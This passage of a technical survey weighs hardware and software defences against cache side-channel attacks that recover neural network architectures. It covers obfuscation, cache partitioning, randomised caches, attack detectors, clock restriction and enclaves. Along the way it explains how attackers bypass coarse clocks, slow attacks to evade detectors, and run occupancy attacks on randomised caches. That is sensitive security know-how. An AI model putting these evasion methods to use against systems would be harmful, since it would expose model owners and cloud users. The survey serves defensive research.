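Li and colleagues' obfuscation tool would mislead an attacker who had learned to read ordinary networks, but an adaptive attacker would learn from obfuscated ones, as in the 2022 attack NeuroUnlock. They designed the tool to alter the number of operations, their running times, and how often they access the cache and main memory. Those totals differ from the detailed record of cache sets that a Prime+Probe attacker collects, so the results may not hold against GANRED or DeepCache.

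Zhao and colleagues consider architecture obfuscation particularly effective for protecting proprietary designs, but warn that it may have more overhead than other methods. But most recent work deals with other threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of defences for phones and other small devices, lists three obfuscation schemes against architecture extraction: GroupCover, DynaMO and ModelObfuscator. It also lists reverse engineering as a target of the last two, but an attacker can reverse engineer a network by taking apart the app that contains it, without using a cache trace.

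*MirageNet* (2026) presents a scheme that protects only weights and assumes attackers have full access to the architecture. It also explains how attackers can detect partial obfuscation. A network's weights normally form a smooth curve when sorted, and disguised weights appear as irregularities in that curve. Disguising only a few of a network's layers could similarly leave detectable irregularities in its cache trace.

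*ObfusBFA* (2025) describes a defence against attackers who sabotage a network by changing bits in memory. A compiler inserts do-nothing instructions at random places, and the operator periodically updates the program with a new pattern. The designers assume that attackers know the method but not the pattern, a sensible standard for any disguise. They rely on earlier work on obfuscation for protection against side channels. The added instructions would alter a program's timing and its code's position in the cache, but not the sizes of its matrices.

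Mindgard, an AI security company, recommends treating compilation as a security control, because the settings in a compiler such as TVM can change how much of a network an attacker can reconstruct from low-level traces. This advice goes further than the current evidence. Running DeepCache against one network compiled with many different settings, with and without retraining the attack on each, would test it directly.

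## Separating users in the cache

A disguised network still leaves a trace in the cache, which an attacker may learn to interpret given enough time. Defences that separate users remove the contention that produces the trace. If the victim's data can never evict the attacker's, the attacker's reads are always fast whatever the victim runs, so the designer of such a defence doesn't need to know anything about neural networks.

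The separation can be complete, as with separate machines, or partial, as with caches that scatter data unpredictably. Complete separation of the cache should stop every attack described so far, but no one cited here has tested it against any of them. The large cloud providers seem to separate their customers' cores and memory but not the last-level cache.

### Dedicated machines

Large cloud providers rent whole physical servers to single customers, which keeps strangers' programs out of the victim's cache.

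The cost depends on how much of the server the customer can use. If the customer's network keeps 4 of 28 cores busy, the customer pays for seven times as many cores as it needs. A customer with enough traffic to fill the server pays little extra.

Renting a server doesn't help if the attacker's code also runs on it. When a service lets customers upload their own networks, one customer may be the attacker, so the provider would need a separate server for each. In Hong and colleagues' malware-detector example, the attacker's browser add-on runs on the victim's own computer.

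### Dividing the cache by ways

Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) divides the cache of a single machine. In an 8-megabyte last-level cache (LLC) with 16 ways, each way holds 512 kilobytes. If the operator gives the victim 12 ways, the victim has 6 megabytes and everyone else has the remaining 2. In each of the 8,192 sets, the victim's data can go into only 12 of the 16 slots, so it never displaces the attacker's lines.

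The victim's matrix library has to adapt to the smaller space. Suppose it normally works in blocks of 256 by 7,168 numbers, at four bytes each:

$$256 \times 7{,}168 \times 4 \text{ bytes} = 7 \text{ MB}.$$

This block fits in the whole cache but not in the victim's share, so the processor would keep discarding parts of it and fetching them again from main memory. A block of 256 by 5,120 takes 5 megabytes and fits in the share. One matrix in an early layer of VGG-16 has 50,176 columns, one for each pixel of a 224 by 224 image. With the smaller blocks, the library would process these columns in ten rounds instead of seven. The arithmetic is the same, but each round adds a little overhead.

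Yan and colleagues expected the slowdown to be acceptable, but two of them were less optimistic in a later paper. In *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) write that partitioning often needs complex hardware and slows programs considerably. They are describing partitioning schemes in general, so their assessment may be too harsh for CAT, which needs no new hardware. Partitioning also affects the other customers, who lose three quarters of the cache in this example.

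Partitioning must be combined with unshared memory, because CAT limits where the processor can put a program's new lines but still lets the program read lines stored elsewhere in the cache. Suppose the attacker and victim share a page of library code. The attacker removes a line from the cache, and the victim's next call brings it back into one of the victim's 12 ways. When the attacker reads the same address, the processor searches all 16 ways and finds the line quickly. Flush+Reload therefore works as well as it did without partitioning, unless each program has a private copy of the library.

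Some hardware designs deal with both problems. Liu and colleagues describe one that stops programs in different security domains from sharing any lines in the LLC. But some programs have good reasons to share data, and *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* (2026) is an attempt to combine strict isolation with support for programs that write to the same memory.

A provider would also like to move ways between customers as their needs change, but this can leak information. If a large layer makes the victim's share grow from 8 ways to 12, the attacker can detect that its own share has shrunk. SecDCP, a 2016 design, avoids this by adjusting the shares only in response to programs that have no secrets. The size of the victim's share then reveals nothing about its layers, but the victim may get less cache than it could use.

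### Locking lines and choosing what to discard

PLCache, a design from 2007, lets a program lock chosen cache lines so that other programs can't push them out. If the victim loads and locks everything it needs before it starts, it loads nothing new while running and so never displaces the attacker's lines.

Locking data in the cache suits an encryption program, whose tables take up a few kilobytes. But VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, which take up roughly 550 megabytes at four bytes each, nearly 70 times the size of the 8-megabyte cache. The victim could lock the library's code instead, which should stop an attacker from using Prime+Probe to monitor particular routines. But the matrices would still pass through the rest of the cache and evict the attacker's lines, and GANRED relies on those evictions.

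SHARP (2017), by Yan, Torrellas and others, changes how the processor chooses which cache line to discard. On chips where a line that leaves the LLC also leaves the private caches, an attacker can evict the victim's code from the LLC and see when the victim fetches it again. Under SHARP, the processor first looks for a line that no core has in its private cache. If there is none, it looks for one that belongs to the program making the request. The victim's most-used code therefore stays in its private cache, where an attacker on another core can't see the victim using it.

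SHARP probably has the same weakness as PLCache when the victim is a neural network, because matrix blocks of several megabytes don't fit in a private cache. Yan and colleagues may be right that designs like these would mitigate their attack, since it monitors code, but that doesn't mean the designs would stop an attack on the overall trace.

### Caches that scatter addresses

To use Prime+Probe, an attacker needs an eviction set, a group of the attacker's own lines that together fill one cache set. In an ordinary cache, certain bits of a line's address determine its set, so the attacker can find lines that compete. A randomised cache first scrambles the address with a secret key. Chakraborty, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy*, compare five designs:

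| Design | Where a new line can go | What the processor discards |
|---|---|---|
| CEASER | One set, chosen by encrypting the address | A line in that set |
| CEASER-S | One set in each half of the cache, with a different key for each half | A line in one of the two sets, with the half chosen at random |
| ScatterCache | A different position in each partition, which can be as small as a single way | A line at one of those positions, with the partition chosen at random |
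| MIRAGE | Anywhere | A random line from the whole cache |
| SassCache | As in ScatterCache, but within a part of the cache assigned to the user | A line in that part |

In CEASER, a design from 2018, each address maps to the same cache set until the key changes. An attacker only needs to find lines that share a set, not work out the key, and faster ways of finding those lines soon broke the design. The older search method takes a number of memory accesses proportional to $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of lines the attacker starts with. The newer method discards lines in groups and takes about $W^2n$ accesses for a cache with $W$ ways. With 100,000 lines and 16 ways, that is about 26 million accesses instead of 10 billion. The attacker can finish before the key changes, unless the processor changes it so often that programs slow down.

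CEASER-S and ScatterCache resist this search because a line may go to a different place each time. Researchers then found attacks in which the attacker watches which of its own lines the victim displaces and gradually eliminates the ones that don't compete with the victim's. Changing the key more often helps here too, with a similar slowdown.

*MIRAGE* (2020), by Gururaj Saileshwar and Moinuddin Qureshi, aims to eliminate eviction sets. Every new line displaces a random line from anywhere in the cache, so no group of lines competes for a particular place. To make this practical, the design stores the labels that identify lines separately from the data and has 75% more labels than data slots, which nearly always leaves a free label in the right set. Saileshwar and Qureshi calculate that the processor would run out of free labels in a set, and have to discard a line from it, about once in 10¹⁷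 years.

A 2023 paper claimed to have forced such conflicts in MIRAGE, but Saileshwar and Qureshi traced the result to a faulty cipher in the paper's simulation. None of the work cited here reports a successful eviction-set attack on a correct implementation of MIRAGE.

### Measuring how much of the cache is in use

In a cache-occupancy attack, the attacker fills a large part of the cache, waits, and measures how much of it the victim has displaced. Scrambling addresses doesn't hide this total, because the attacker can measure it without knowing which set the victim used.

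Consider a 16-megabyte cache like MIRAGE, with $N = 262{,}144$ lines, of which the attacker holds $a$. If the victim brings in $v$ new lines, and each displaces a random line, the attacker can expect to lose

$$a\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{v}\right]$$

lines. Suppose the attacker holds half the cache, and compare two layers of a neural network:

| New data the layer brings in | New lines | Attacker's lines lost |
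|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 16,384 | about 7,900 |
| 2 MB | 32,768 | about 15,400 |

The victim's random choices would change these totals by only about a hundred lines, so the attacker can easily tell the layers apart. The attacker learns the layer's size, which was the goal, without knowing which addresses the victim used.

Liu and Srivastava found nearly the same pattern in every cache set they examined with GANRED, so the attacker can use any part of the cache. Randomisation protects a secret concentrated in a few addresses, such as an entry in an encryption table, but a neural network's secret is spread across the whole cache.

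An occupancy attack gives the attacker less detail than Prime+Probe. If reading each line takes 50 cycles, checking 131,072 lines on a 2-gigahertz processor takes about 3 milliseconds. During a layer that lasts 10 milliseconds, the attacker could measure total occupancy several times but could not see the short repeating patterns that DeepCache uses. No paper cited here reports an attempt to match candidate layers to a victim with such coarse measurements.

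The closest experiment used ordinary programs. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated an attacker who occupied 15% of the LLC and tried to identify which program from a standard benchmark collection was running on another core. The attacker first recorded how many cache misses each program caused, then made 500 predictions. The attack worked on every design except SassCache. MIRAGE was among the most vulnerable designs, and ScatterCache was somewhat less vulnerable.

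Recognising a program is much like recognising a public neural network, so this result is worrying. But the simulated attacker read the number of misses from the simulator's counter, whereas a real attacker has to infer it from noisy timings.

SassCache did well because it partly separates users, letting each reach only 63% of the cache in the recommended setting. If the processor chose each user's part independently, two users would still share about 40% of the cache (0.63 × 0.63).

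Two earlier papers had warned of occupancy attacks. *CacheFX* (2022), a framework for comparing cache designs, found that when any line can go anywhere in the cache, occupancy attacks need far fewer encryptions than attacks with eviction sets. *A short note on the paper 'Are Randomized Caches Really Random?'* (2023) used a simple simulation to argue that MIRAGE is even more vulnerable to occupancy attacks than an ordinary cache.

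### The dispute over MIRAGE

Chakraborty and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, also claimed the first full recovery of an encryption key from a randomised cache. The victim program used AES, a standard encryption method, and the cache was MIRAGE.

Cao and Saileshwar (2025), in *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE*, traced the result to the simulation, which restarted the random number generator from the same value, 42, before each encryption. The random choices of which lines to discard were therefore identical every time, and the small effects of the key stood out. With a fresh starting value each time, the random choices changed the attacker's timings by around 100,000 cycles, compared with a few thousand for the victim's activity. Even after thousands of encryptions, the attacker did little better than guessing the key.

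They also found that the analysis used about six times as many measurements as reported, and that the simulated private cache held 512 bytes, not the 512 kilobytes stated in the paper. Saileshwar has an interest in MIRAGE's reputation, but the correction is convincing, and he and Cao published the code so that others can check it.

Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum*, replied that the corrected version still leaks. They encrypted the same input under two keys, and the attacker's timings differed by more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻¹²). This is evidence of some leakage, but telling two chosen keys apart is much easier than recovering an unknown one. They left full key recovery on the corrected design to later work.

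Both sides accept that randomised caches without partitions leak information through occupancy, which is the point that matters most for neural networks. Cao and Saileshwar write that every such cache leaks some information this way, and that MIRAGE's designers never claimed to prevent it. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that designers should isolate users to stop them competing for the cache.

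A neural network should also be a much easier target than AES, because a layer may read megabytes of data, while an encryption reads from a few kilobytes of tables. In the example above, the two layers differed by about 7,500 displaced lines. If each line adds 100 cycles to the attacker's measurement, the timings differ by 750,000 cycles, well above the variation that hid the AES key. MIRAGE could therefore plausibly keep an encryption key safe and still reveal the sizes of large layers, though this is an inference that no one cited here has tested.

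### From simulation to hardware

Until recently, estimates of the overhead of randomised caches came mostly from simulations. In *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026) built four designs into complete computers on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to test a design before manufacture. The computers ran Linux and could finish whole benchmark programs, averaging 290 billion instructions each.

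The slowdowns were larger than the designers of these caches had suggested, mainly because some designs forced the processor to run at a lower clock speed. Wang and colleagues then reworked the slowest parts of the circuits without changing how each design scatters or discards lines:

| Design | Slowdown on general programs | Slowdown on graph programs | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 3.9% | 7.1% | No redesign needed |
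| CEASER-S | 18.9% | 19.2% | 9.0% and 11.5% |
| SassCache | 11.5% | 17.2% | 6.8% and 14.3% |
| MIRAGE | 34.9% | 32.4% | 13.4% and 15.5% |

Apart from the clock speed, most of the loss came from the time it takes to scramble an address. An ordinary cache with the same three-cycle delay lost nearly as much performance as ScatterCache and MIRAGE. The exception was SassCache, which resisted occupancy attacks best. It wasted the most cache because each program could use only part of it, and it had 42% to 53% more cache misses as a result.

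A neural network might lose less than the table suggests. The loss grew with how often a program used the LLC, and a well-tuned matrix library does much of its work in the private caches. Wang and colleagues didn't benchmark a neural network or attack the machines they built.

### Which defences operators can use, and how far the evidence goes

Today an operator can rent a dedicated machine or buy an Intel processor with CAT. PLCache, SHARP and SecDCP are research designs. The randomised caches have reached the FPGA prototype stage, but none of the work cited here reports one in a commercial processor.

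No one cited here has tested any of these defences against an attack on a neural network. Liu and colleagues expect general cache defences to protect neural networks, but they reason from work on other victim programs, mostly encryption. This reasoning is strong for complete separation, because if no victim can displace the attacker's lines, a neural network can't either. It is much weaker for locking, replacement rules and randomisation, because those designs work best when the victim's sensitive data are small.

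Someone could test partitioning directly on a suitable existing Intel server by running GANRED with CAT off and then on, using private copies of the library both times. If the attacker's trace still varied with the victim's layers when CAT was on, something other than the LLC's ways would be leaking information.

### Cache attacks in public clouds

The attacks on neural networks described so far were run on quiet machines under the researchers' control. According to Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, Amazon's security paper on the Nitro System, which runs its virtual machines, dismisses Prime+Probe attacks on the LLC as impractical in the cloud.

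Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues tested this belief on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in short-lived containers. An attacker there has to get onto the victim's machine, build eviction sets, find the cache sets that matter, and record the victim's activity before either container disappears.

For the first step, co-location, they rely on their earlier work, in which they placed attacking containers on the same machines as a large portion of a chosen victim's containers. The 2024 experiment starts with co-location already achieved.

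Noise was severe on Cloud Run, where background programs used a given LLC set 11.5 times per millisecond, compared with 0.29 times on a quiet laboratory machine. The noise was no lower between 3 and 5 in the morning. The best existing method of building eviction sets succeeded 99% of the time in the laboratory and 56% in the cloud. It would have needed more than 14 hours to cover all 57,344 sets, but a Cloud Run request can last at most one hour. The researchers' faster method took 2.4 minutes.

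To find the right set, the attacker looked for accesses at regular intervals. The victim used an outdated version of the OpenSSL encryption library, which repeats a loop for every bit of a secret number and uses one particular set about every 4,850 cycles. Short recordings showed 50 accesses to that set and 48 to an unrelated one, so the counts didn't distinguish them. But a frequency analysis showed a clear peak at the expected rate only for the right set.

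The researchers tried the complete attack on 52 pairs of containers that already shared a machine and found a signal in 47. They recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits from those 47 victims, with an average error rate of 3%. The attack took about 19 seconds on average. All the victims were the researchers' own containers.

This is good evidence that an attacker can get usable LLC traces in a commercial cloud, at least when they can trigger the victim by sending it requests. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because the victim was encryption code with known timing, at one known location, and no one cited here has recovered an architecture from a stranger's machine in a cloud.

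A rough calculation suggests that the noise wouldn't protect a network. Suppose the network brings 10 gigabytes of data per second into the cache. That is about 2.7 accesses per set per millisecond if the cache has 64-byte lines and 57,344 sets, well below the background rate of 11.5. But an attacker who could add up the activity in 64 sets would count about 174 accesses per millisecond from the network and 736 from everything else. If the background accesses were independent, their total would typically vary by $\sqrt{736} \approx 27$, so the network would stand out.

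Real background activity comes in bursts, and some of it may come from other neural networks, so the attacker would probably need many runs. Matrix multiplication is rhythmic, so the frequency analysis might be useful. A GANRED attacker would need to share the victim's machine only while recording, and could run the trial networks later on another machine of the same type.

### What cloud providers separate

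Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues describe two isolation policies in public clouds, neither of which stops an attacker on another core from using Prime+Probe on the LLC. Providers generally don't let two customers use the same core at the same time, which protects the private caches and rules out the version of DeepCache that monitors L1. The researchers write that clouds have also disabled memory de-duplication between customers. They expect that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds may be vulnerable too, but they tested only Google's.

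CAT would be awkward to use for every customer on such servers. The most common Cloud Run processor in the study has 11 ways in its LLC, so a provider could create at most 11 separate shares, each of 3.5 megabytes, on a machine that may run many more containers. The provider could give separate shares to a few customers with valuable networks and let the other customers use the rest of the cache together.

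Those customers might still be exposed. On these Intel server chips, the LLC doesn't track lines that only one core is using. The processor lists them in a separate shared table, the snoop filter, which has its own sets and ways. When the processor removes an entry from this table, it also removes the line from the core's private cache. An attacker can therefore fill a set of the snoop filter and detect when the victim displaces one of the attacker's entries. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues recorded their victims this way. Dividing the ways of the LLC wouldn't necessarily divide the snoop filter, and none of the work cited here tests CAT against this version of the attack.

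## Detecting the attack and coarsening the clock

An operator who still lets strangers' programs share a cache can look for signs of an attack and respond, or deny the attacker the precise clock that Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe need. Detectors catch nearly every ordinary attack on encryption programs in laboratory tests. But they mostly look for unusual cache misses, and a neural network causes huge numbers of misses even when nobody is attacking it. Restricting the clock can hide a single cache miss, but it does little to hide a layer that runs for half a second.

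### Signs that an attack leaves in the victim

When an attacker pushes the victim's data out of the cache, the victim has to fetch it again and so has more cache misses than usual. Processors count these misses in registers called performance counters, which programmers normally use to find slow code.

Briongos and Malagón (2017), in *CacheShield*, recorded 30 counters on an Intel desktop processor while it ran two encryption methods, AES and RSA, with and without a Flush+Reload attack. Misses in the last-level cache (LLC) were the best indicator:

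| Victim | Misses per operation, no attack | Misses per operation, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AES, attacker flushes one line | 0.0002 | 0.92 |
| AES, attacker flushes four lines | 0.0002 | 3.56 |
| RSA | 1.12 | 2,601 |

CacheShield reads the victim's misses every 100 microseconds and keeps a running score. It also counts clock cycles, to tell when the victim is idle. If reading $k$ shows $m_k$ misses, the new score is

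$$g_k = \max\left\{0,\; g_{k-1} + \ln\frac{m_k + 1}{|m_k - \mu| + 1}\right\},$$

where $\mu$ is the estimated number of misses per reading during an attack. This estimate starts at 12.5 and moves 5% of the way towards each new reading. A reading of 12 misses adds about 2.2 to the score, and a reading of zero subtracts about 2.6. With a threshold of 10, five readings of 12 in a row would raise the alarm, after half a millisecond, while an isolated burst would soon be forgotten.

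*SpyDetector* (Külah, Dinçer and colleagues, 2019) combines the victim's miss rate with its share of all cache accesses and how often the operating system gives it a turn on the processor. According to Liu and colleagues, SpyDetector sets the alarm threshold by k-means clustering, which sorts readings into groups of similar values.

### Results on encryption programs

*Real time detection of cache-based side-channel attacks using Hardware Performance Counters* (Chiappetta, Savas and Yilmaz, 2015) describes a promising early detector. It caught attackers in about a fifth of the time an attack needs, with no false alarms in the test environment and no measurable slowdown.

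Külah and colleagues tested SpyDetector on AES and on ECDSA, a digital signature method. The appendices to *SpyDetector* report average slowdowns of 0.18% with a simulated workload and 1.76% alongside a web server. In the harder web-server tests, the average F-measure fell as low as 0.78, the score a detector would get if it caught 78% of attacks and 78% of its alarms were genuine.

The most informative comparison is in *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* (2026). Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues compared their own detector, PDM, with CacheShield and a 2020 detector by Cho and colleagues, both of which they rebuilt from published descriptions. PDM runs inside the victim's program and repeatedly times reads of chosen addresses, without using performance counters. A slow read suggests that somebody has removed the line from the cache.

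| Detector | Conditions | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheShield | Victim idle | 15.6% | 0.16% |
| CacheShield | Victim under normal load | 99.1% | 0.28% |
| CacheShield | Five memory-heavy processes on the victim's core | 98.2% | 0.79% |
| Cho and colleagues | A compiler also running | 100% | 68.2% |
| PDM | Victim under normal load | 99.8% | 0.32% |
| PDM | A compiler also running | 99.8% | 0.71% |

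Cho and colleagues' detector monitors every process on the machine, and it wrongly flagged the compiler as an attacker because the compiler had 25 times as many cache misses as the attack. CacheShield and PDM avoid this error by monitoring only the victim.

CacheShield needs the counters, which Amazon disables on shared machines and provides only on dedicated ones, as Daneshmand and colleagues point out. Unless the provider changes its policy, a customer can use CacheShield only where there are no other customers to guard against. PDM does not have this problem, and it worked on Amazon's cloud, though Daneshmand and colleagues left Prime+Probe out of that test to avoid disturbing other customers.

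### When the victim is a neural network

All three groups ran their cache attacks against encryption programs. Such a program keeps its small tables in the cache, so CacheShield can assume that it will have almost no cache misses after the first moments unless it is under attack.

A neural network breaks this assumption. One that loads 10 gigabytes per second into the cache in 64-byte lines has about 15,600 misses every 100 microseconds. CacheShield's score rises whenever a reading is more than half of $\mu$, and $\mu$ would climb towards 15,600. Unless it was redesigned, the detector would soon raise a false alarm.

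A detector that learns how many misses the network normally has and looks for an excess could still fail on a busy server. An attacker who monitors one set of a 16-way cache can displace at most 16 of the victim's lines per round. At one round per reading, that adds 0.1% to the network's misses. Other programs would cause much larger fluctuations. On Google's Cloud Run, background programs used each of 57,344 sets about once every 100 microseconds.

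SpyDetector's results show the same masking on a smaller scale. In tests where the AES program made about 1.3 million cache accesses per turn on the processor instead of about 3,000, the readings with and without an attacker overlapped, which made the attacker hard to detect. In the web-server tests, detection also tended to be worse when the attacker disturbed fewer cache sets.

PDM might do better against an attacker who monitors library code, because it can watch the addresses of the matrix routines and ignore the matrices. But a GANRED attacker can use almost any cache set. By default PDM watches 8 kilobytes, or 128 lines, which cover at most 128 of the 8,192 sets in an 8-megabyte LLC. It can watch up to 512 kilobytes, enough in principle for one line in every set, but the network's own data would keep evicting those lines. The network in this example would bring in 3 megabytes of data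 during the 0.3 milliseconds that PDM waits between reads.

### Slow attackers

An attacker can also pause between measurements to disturb the victim less. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this with Flush+Reload. CacheShield's detection rate began to fall when they slowed the attack more than 32-fold, and that of PDM's faster classifier began to fall at 128-fold. Cho and colleagues' detector caught none of the slowed attacks.

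Daneshmand and colleagues consider the attack impractical when it is slowed 32-fold to 1,024-fold, because it takes too long and fails more often. That is reasonable for encryption, where an operation may last a few milliseconds or less, but neural network layers can last much longer. In the traces Liu and Srivastava plotted for GANRED, convolutional layers ran for about 2 × 10⁹ to 1.6 × 10¹⁰ clock cycles, or 0.5 to 4 seconds at 4 gigahertz. If a normal round of measurement takes 5,000 cycles, an attacker slowed 1,024-fold could still take about 390 measurements of the shortest of these layers. The attacker would miss the short patterns DeepCache relies on, but might still see when a layer starts and ends and how heavily it uses the cache.

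### False alarms on a busy server

PDM's faster classifier raised a false alarm on 0.02% of checks over 12 hours without attacks. At that rate, a detector that checks for an attack 100 times a second would raise one false alarm every 50 seconds, or 1,728 a day.

Now suppose that an attacker uses the server for ten minutes a year, so the chance that a random check falls during an attack is about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. If the detector catches 99% of those checks, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

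$$\frac{0.99 \times 1.9\times10^{-5}}{0.99 \times 1.9\times10^{-5} + 0.0002} \approx 8.6\%.$$

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1,728 | 8.6% |
| 0.28% | 24,192 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 86,400 | 0.2% |

The last row shows why a high accuracy figure can mislead. *Attack Detection with Microarchitectural Traces* (da Silva Barros, 2025) reports more than 99% accuracy at best on a single type of machine, and 98% across types after some retraining. But a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of checks on healthy machines would overwhelm the operator with false alarms.

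If false alarms were independent, an operator could wait for several alarms in a row before acting. Two false alarms in a row would occur on only 0.000004% of checks, and nearly all pairs of alarms would be genuine. But a busy neighbour can cause a long run of false alarms, as the compiler did, so PDM responds in two stages. The fast classifier triggers a harmless response within about 7 milliseconds, loading the watched data into the cache so often that the attacker's measurements become useless. A slower classifier, which raised almost no false alarms in the tests, then determines whether to take drastic action such as moving the program to another machine.

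Repetition can also help the defender, because a GANRED attacker who records 50 runs gives the detector 50 chances to catch the attack. If the detector had an independent 15% chance of catching it in each run, it would fail in all 50 only 0.03% of the time. Repetition would not help the defender if the network's own cache misses always hid the attacker's effect.

### Restricting the clock

Liu and colleagues describe limiting how often a program may read the processor's timestamp and making the readings coarser. An operator can also add random errors to the readings. These measures aim to stop the attacker from telling cache hits from misses, which the attacker must do to obtain a cache trace.

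The attacker also uses time on a much larger scale, to tell one layer from another. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* notes that different types of layer take different amounts of time. The table compares the two scales, using Yarom and Falkner's measurements of single reads:

| What the attacker times | Clock cycles | Time at 4 gigahertz | Ticks of a clock that advances once per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|
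| A read from the cache | 44 | 11 nanoseconds | 0.01 |
| A read from main memory | about 280 | 70 nanoseconds | 0.07 |
| GANRED's shortest plotted convolutional layer | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.5 seconds | 500,000 |
| GANRED's longest plotted convolutional layer | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4 seconds | 4 million |

A clock with one-microsecond ticks is usually too coarse to distinguish a cache hit from a miss, but it can still time the layers almost perfectly, because even a 10-millisecond layer would last 10,000 ticks. Disguising the layers would require a clock error of a large fraction of a second, which would disrupt many ordinary programs.

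GANRED's search is slower when layers take longer to run. At half a second per layer, a search that reran every earlier layer and recorded each trial 50 times would take about 55 days on one machine, compared with 26 hours at a hundredth of a second per layer. The attacker could divide the trials among several machines.

### Ways around a coarse clock

A cache-occupancy attack does not need fine timing because it times many reads together. An 8-megabyte cache holds 131,072 lines. Reading that many lines one after another would take roughly 1.4 milliseconds if all were in the cache and 9 milliseconds if none were. A clock that advanced only once per millisecond could distinguish about eight levels of cache use. The attacker could repeat the measurement more than 50 times during a layer that takes half a second to run.

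The attacker can also make a clock. Briongos and Malagón note that one thread of a program can keep increasing a number while another thread reads it. If the number rises every few cycles, the gap between a hit and a miss is tens of counts. Blocking this would mean restricting the memory sharing between threads that many ordinary programs rely on.

Some attacks need no clock. Daneshmand and colleagues list Prime+Abort, from 2017, among the variants of Prime+Probe. It relies on TSX, a feature of some Intel processors that interrupts a group of memory operations when certain data leave the cache. From the interruption, the attacker learns what a timed read would have revealed. An operator can block this attack by disabling TSX, but not by restricting the clock.

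A provider that coarsened the clock for all customers would also disable the PDM detector, which uses the processor's timestamp to tell its own cache hits from misses.

### Noise and averaging

Averaging 50 traces, as in GANRED, cuts independent noise about sevenfold. Suppose two candidate layers differ by 4 cache misses per interval and a single trace has a typical error of 10. One trace can't reliably separate the layers, but averaging 50 reduces the error to about 1.4.

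Adding seven times as much noise restores the original uncertainty, but an attacker can overcome it with about 50 times as many traces, or 2,500. The attacker would collect them in under two days from a service that answers one query a minute.

Random error in the clock averages out in the same way. If each timed read is off by about 1 microsecond, the error hides the 59-nanosecond gap between a hit and a miss. Averaging 5,000 reads reduces the error to 14 nanoseconds, which is small enough to estimate what share of them missed. The attacker may not need 5,000 runs to collect these reads, because a layer repeats the same work many times. At 5,000 cycles per measurement, 5,000 measurements take about 6 milliseconds, so they could all come from a single layer.

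Rounding the clock also leaves a usable signal, as long as the reads start at random moments between ticks. With one-microsecond ticks, a read from the cache spans a tick about 1% of the time and a read from main memory about 7%. Over 5,000 reads of each kind, the clock ticks during about 55 cache reads and 350 memory reads.

Averaging over many runs doesn't remove errors that are the same in every run, but a GANRED attacker could reproduce them by running the trial networks under the same restricted clock. Liu and colleagues cite no test of a restricted clock against an attack on a neural network.

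## Moving the model into enclaves, encrypted computation or GPUs

An operator can also avoid ordinary shared execution by running the network inside an enclave, on encrypted data or on a GPU. Enclaves and encrypted computation protect the weights and the users' data, but an attacker can still learn the sizes and order of the layers from the trace. A separate GPU moves the arithmetic out of the CPU's cache, and the attacks described so far mostly depend on observing that arithmetic. But where customers share GPU hardware, researchers have found other ways for one customer to learn about another's network.

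### What memory encryption protects

Intel's SGX, the best-known early enclave technology, isolates part of a single program. Newer server processors use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to isolate a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's data before writing them to main memory and decrypts them when it reads them back. A cloud operator could copy a network's weights and its users' inputs from the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, but would find only ciphertext in the memory of a confidential one.

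The processor can't do arithmetic on encrypted data, so its caches hold the data decrypted. Other programs can't read those cache lines, but the lines still take up space. A 5-megabyte matrix block displaces as many of another program's lines with memory encryption as without it, and Prime+Probe relies only on that displacement.

How much an enclave helps depends on who is attacking. It greatly improves protection against the cloud operator, even if some information leaks. But it does almost nothing more to hide the model's architecture from another customer, because ordinary virtual machines already stop customers from reading one another's memory.

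### Early enclaves for neural networks

Researchers demonstrated cache attacks on SGX soon after Intel released it. In *Malware Guard Extension* (2017), Schwarz, Weiser and colleagues used Prime+Probe from inside one enclave to spy on another enclave on the same machine. They recovered 96% of an RSA encryption key from a single trace and the whole key from 11 traces. Running the attack inside an enclave hid it from anyone who inspected the machine's software.

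Two systems from 2018 put neural networks into enclaves. Grover, Tople and colleagues built one of them, Privado, after showing that an enclave's memory accesses revealed what was in an encrypted image. An attacker who saw only the accesses could classify handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. The leak came from steps that depend on the data, such as a ReLU that takes one branch for negative numbers and another for positive ones. Privado rewrites those steps so that every input produces the same accesses, which slowed 11 networks by about 17% on average. This hides the input, but the accesses still differ from one network to another.

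In Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh, the enclave sends the heavy arithmetic to a faster GPU that it doesn't trust. To hide an input $x$, the enclave adds random numbers $r$ to it, and later subtracts a correction that it calculated in advance:

$$W(x+r) - Wr = Wx.$$

The GPU's operator never learns $x$, but the GPU must hold the weight matrix $W$ to do the multiplication. Slalom therefore reveals each layer's dimensions and weights to the operator.

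### What a malicious host can still see

Confidential virtual machines can still leak information through the cache. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of Intel TDX, reports that most deployments exclude leakage through shared hardware from their threat model. It adds that TDX leaves developers to assess and contain such leaks, and that earlier researchers have already used Prime+Probe against it. Intel has taken some measures to make these attacks harder, including one against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the guest after every instruction.

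Hornetz and colleagues studied an attacker who controls the host, the software that manages the virtual machines. They found several ways to observe a guest on three recent Intel server processors. Two are especially relevant to neural networks:

- The host may temporarily block parts of the guest's memory, because it sometimes needs to move them. When the guest touches a blocked page, the processor informs the host. The host records the page, unblocks it and waits for the next one. This produces an ordered list of the pages the guest uses.
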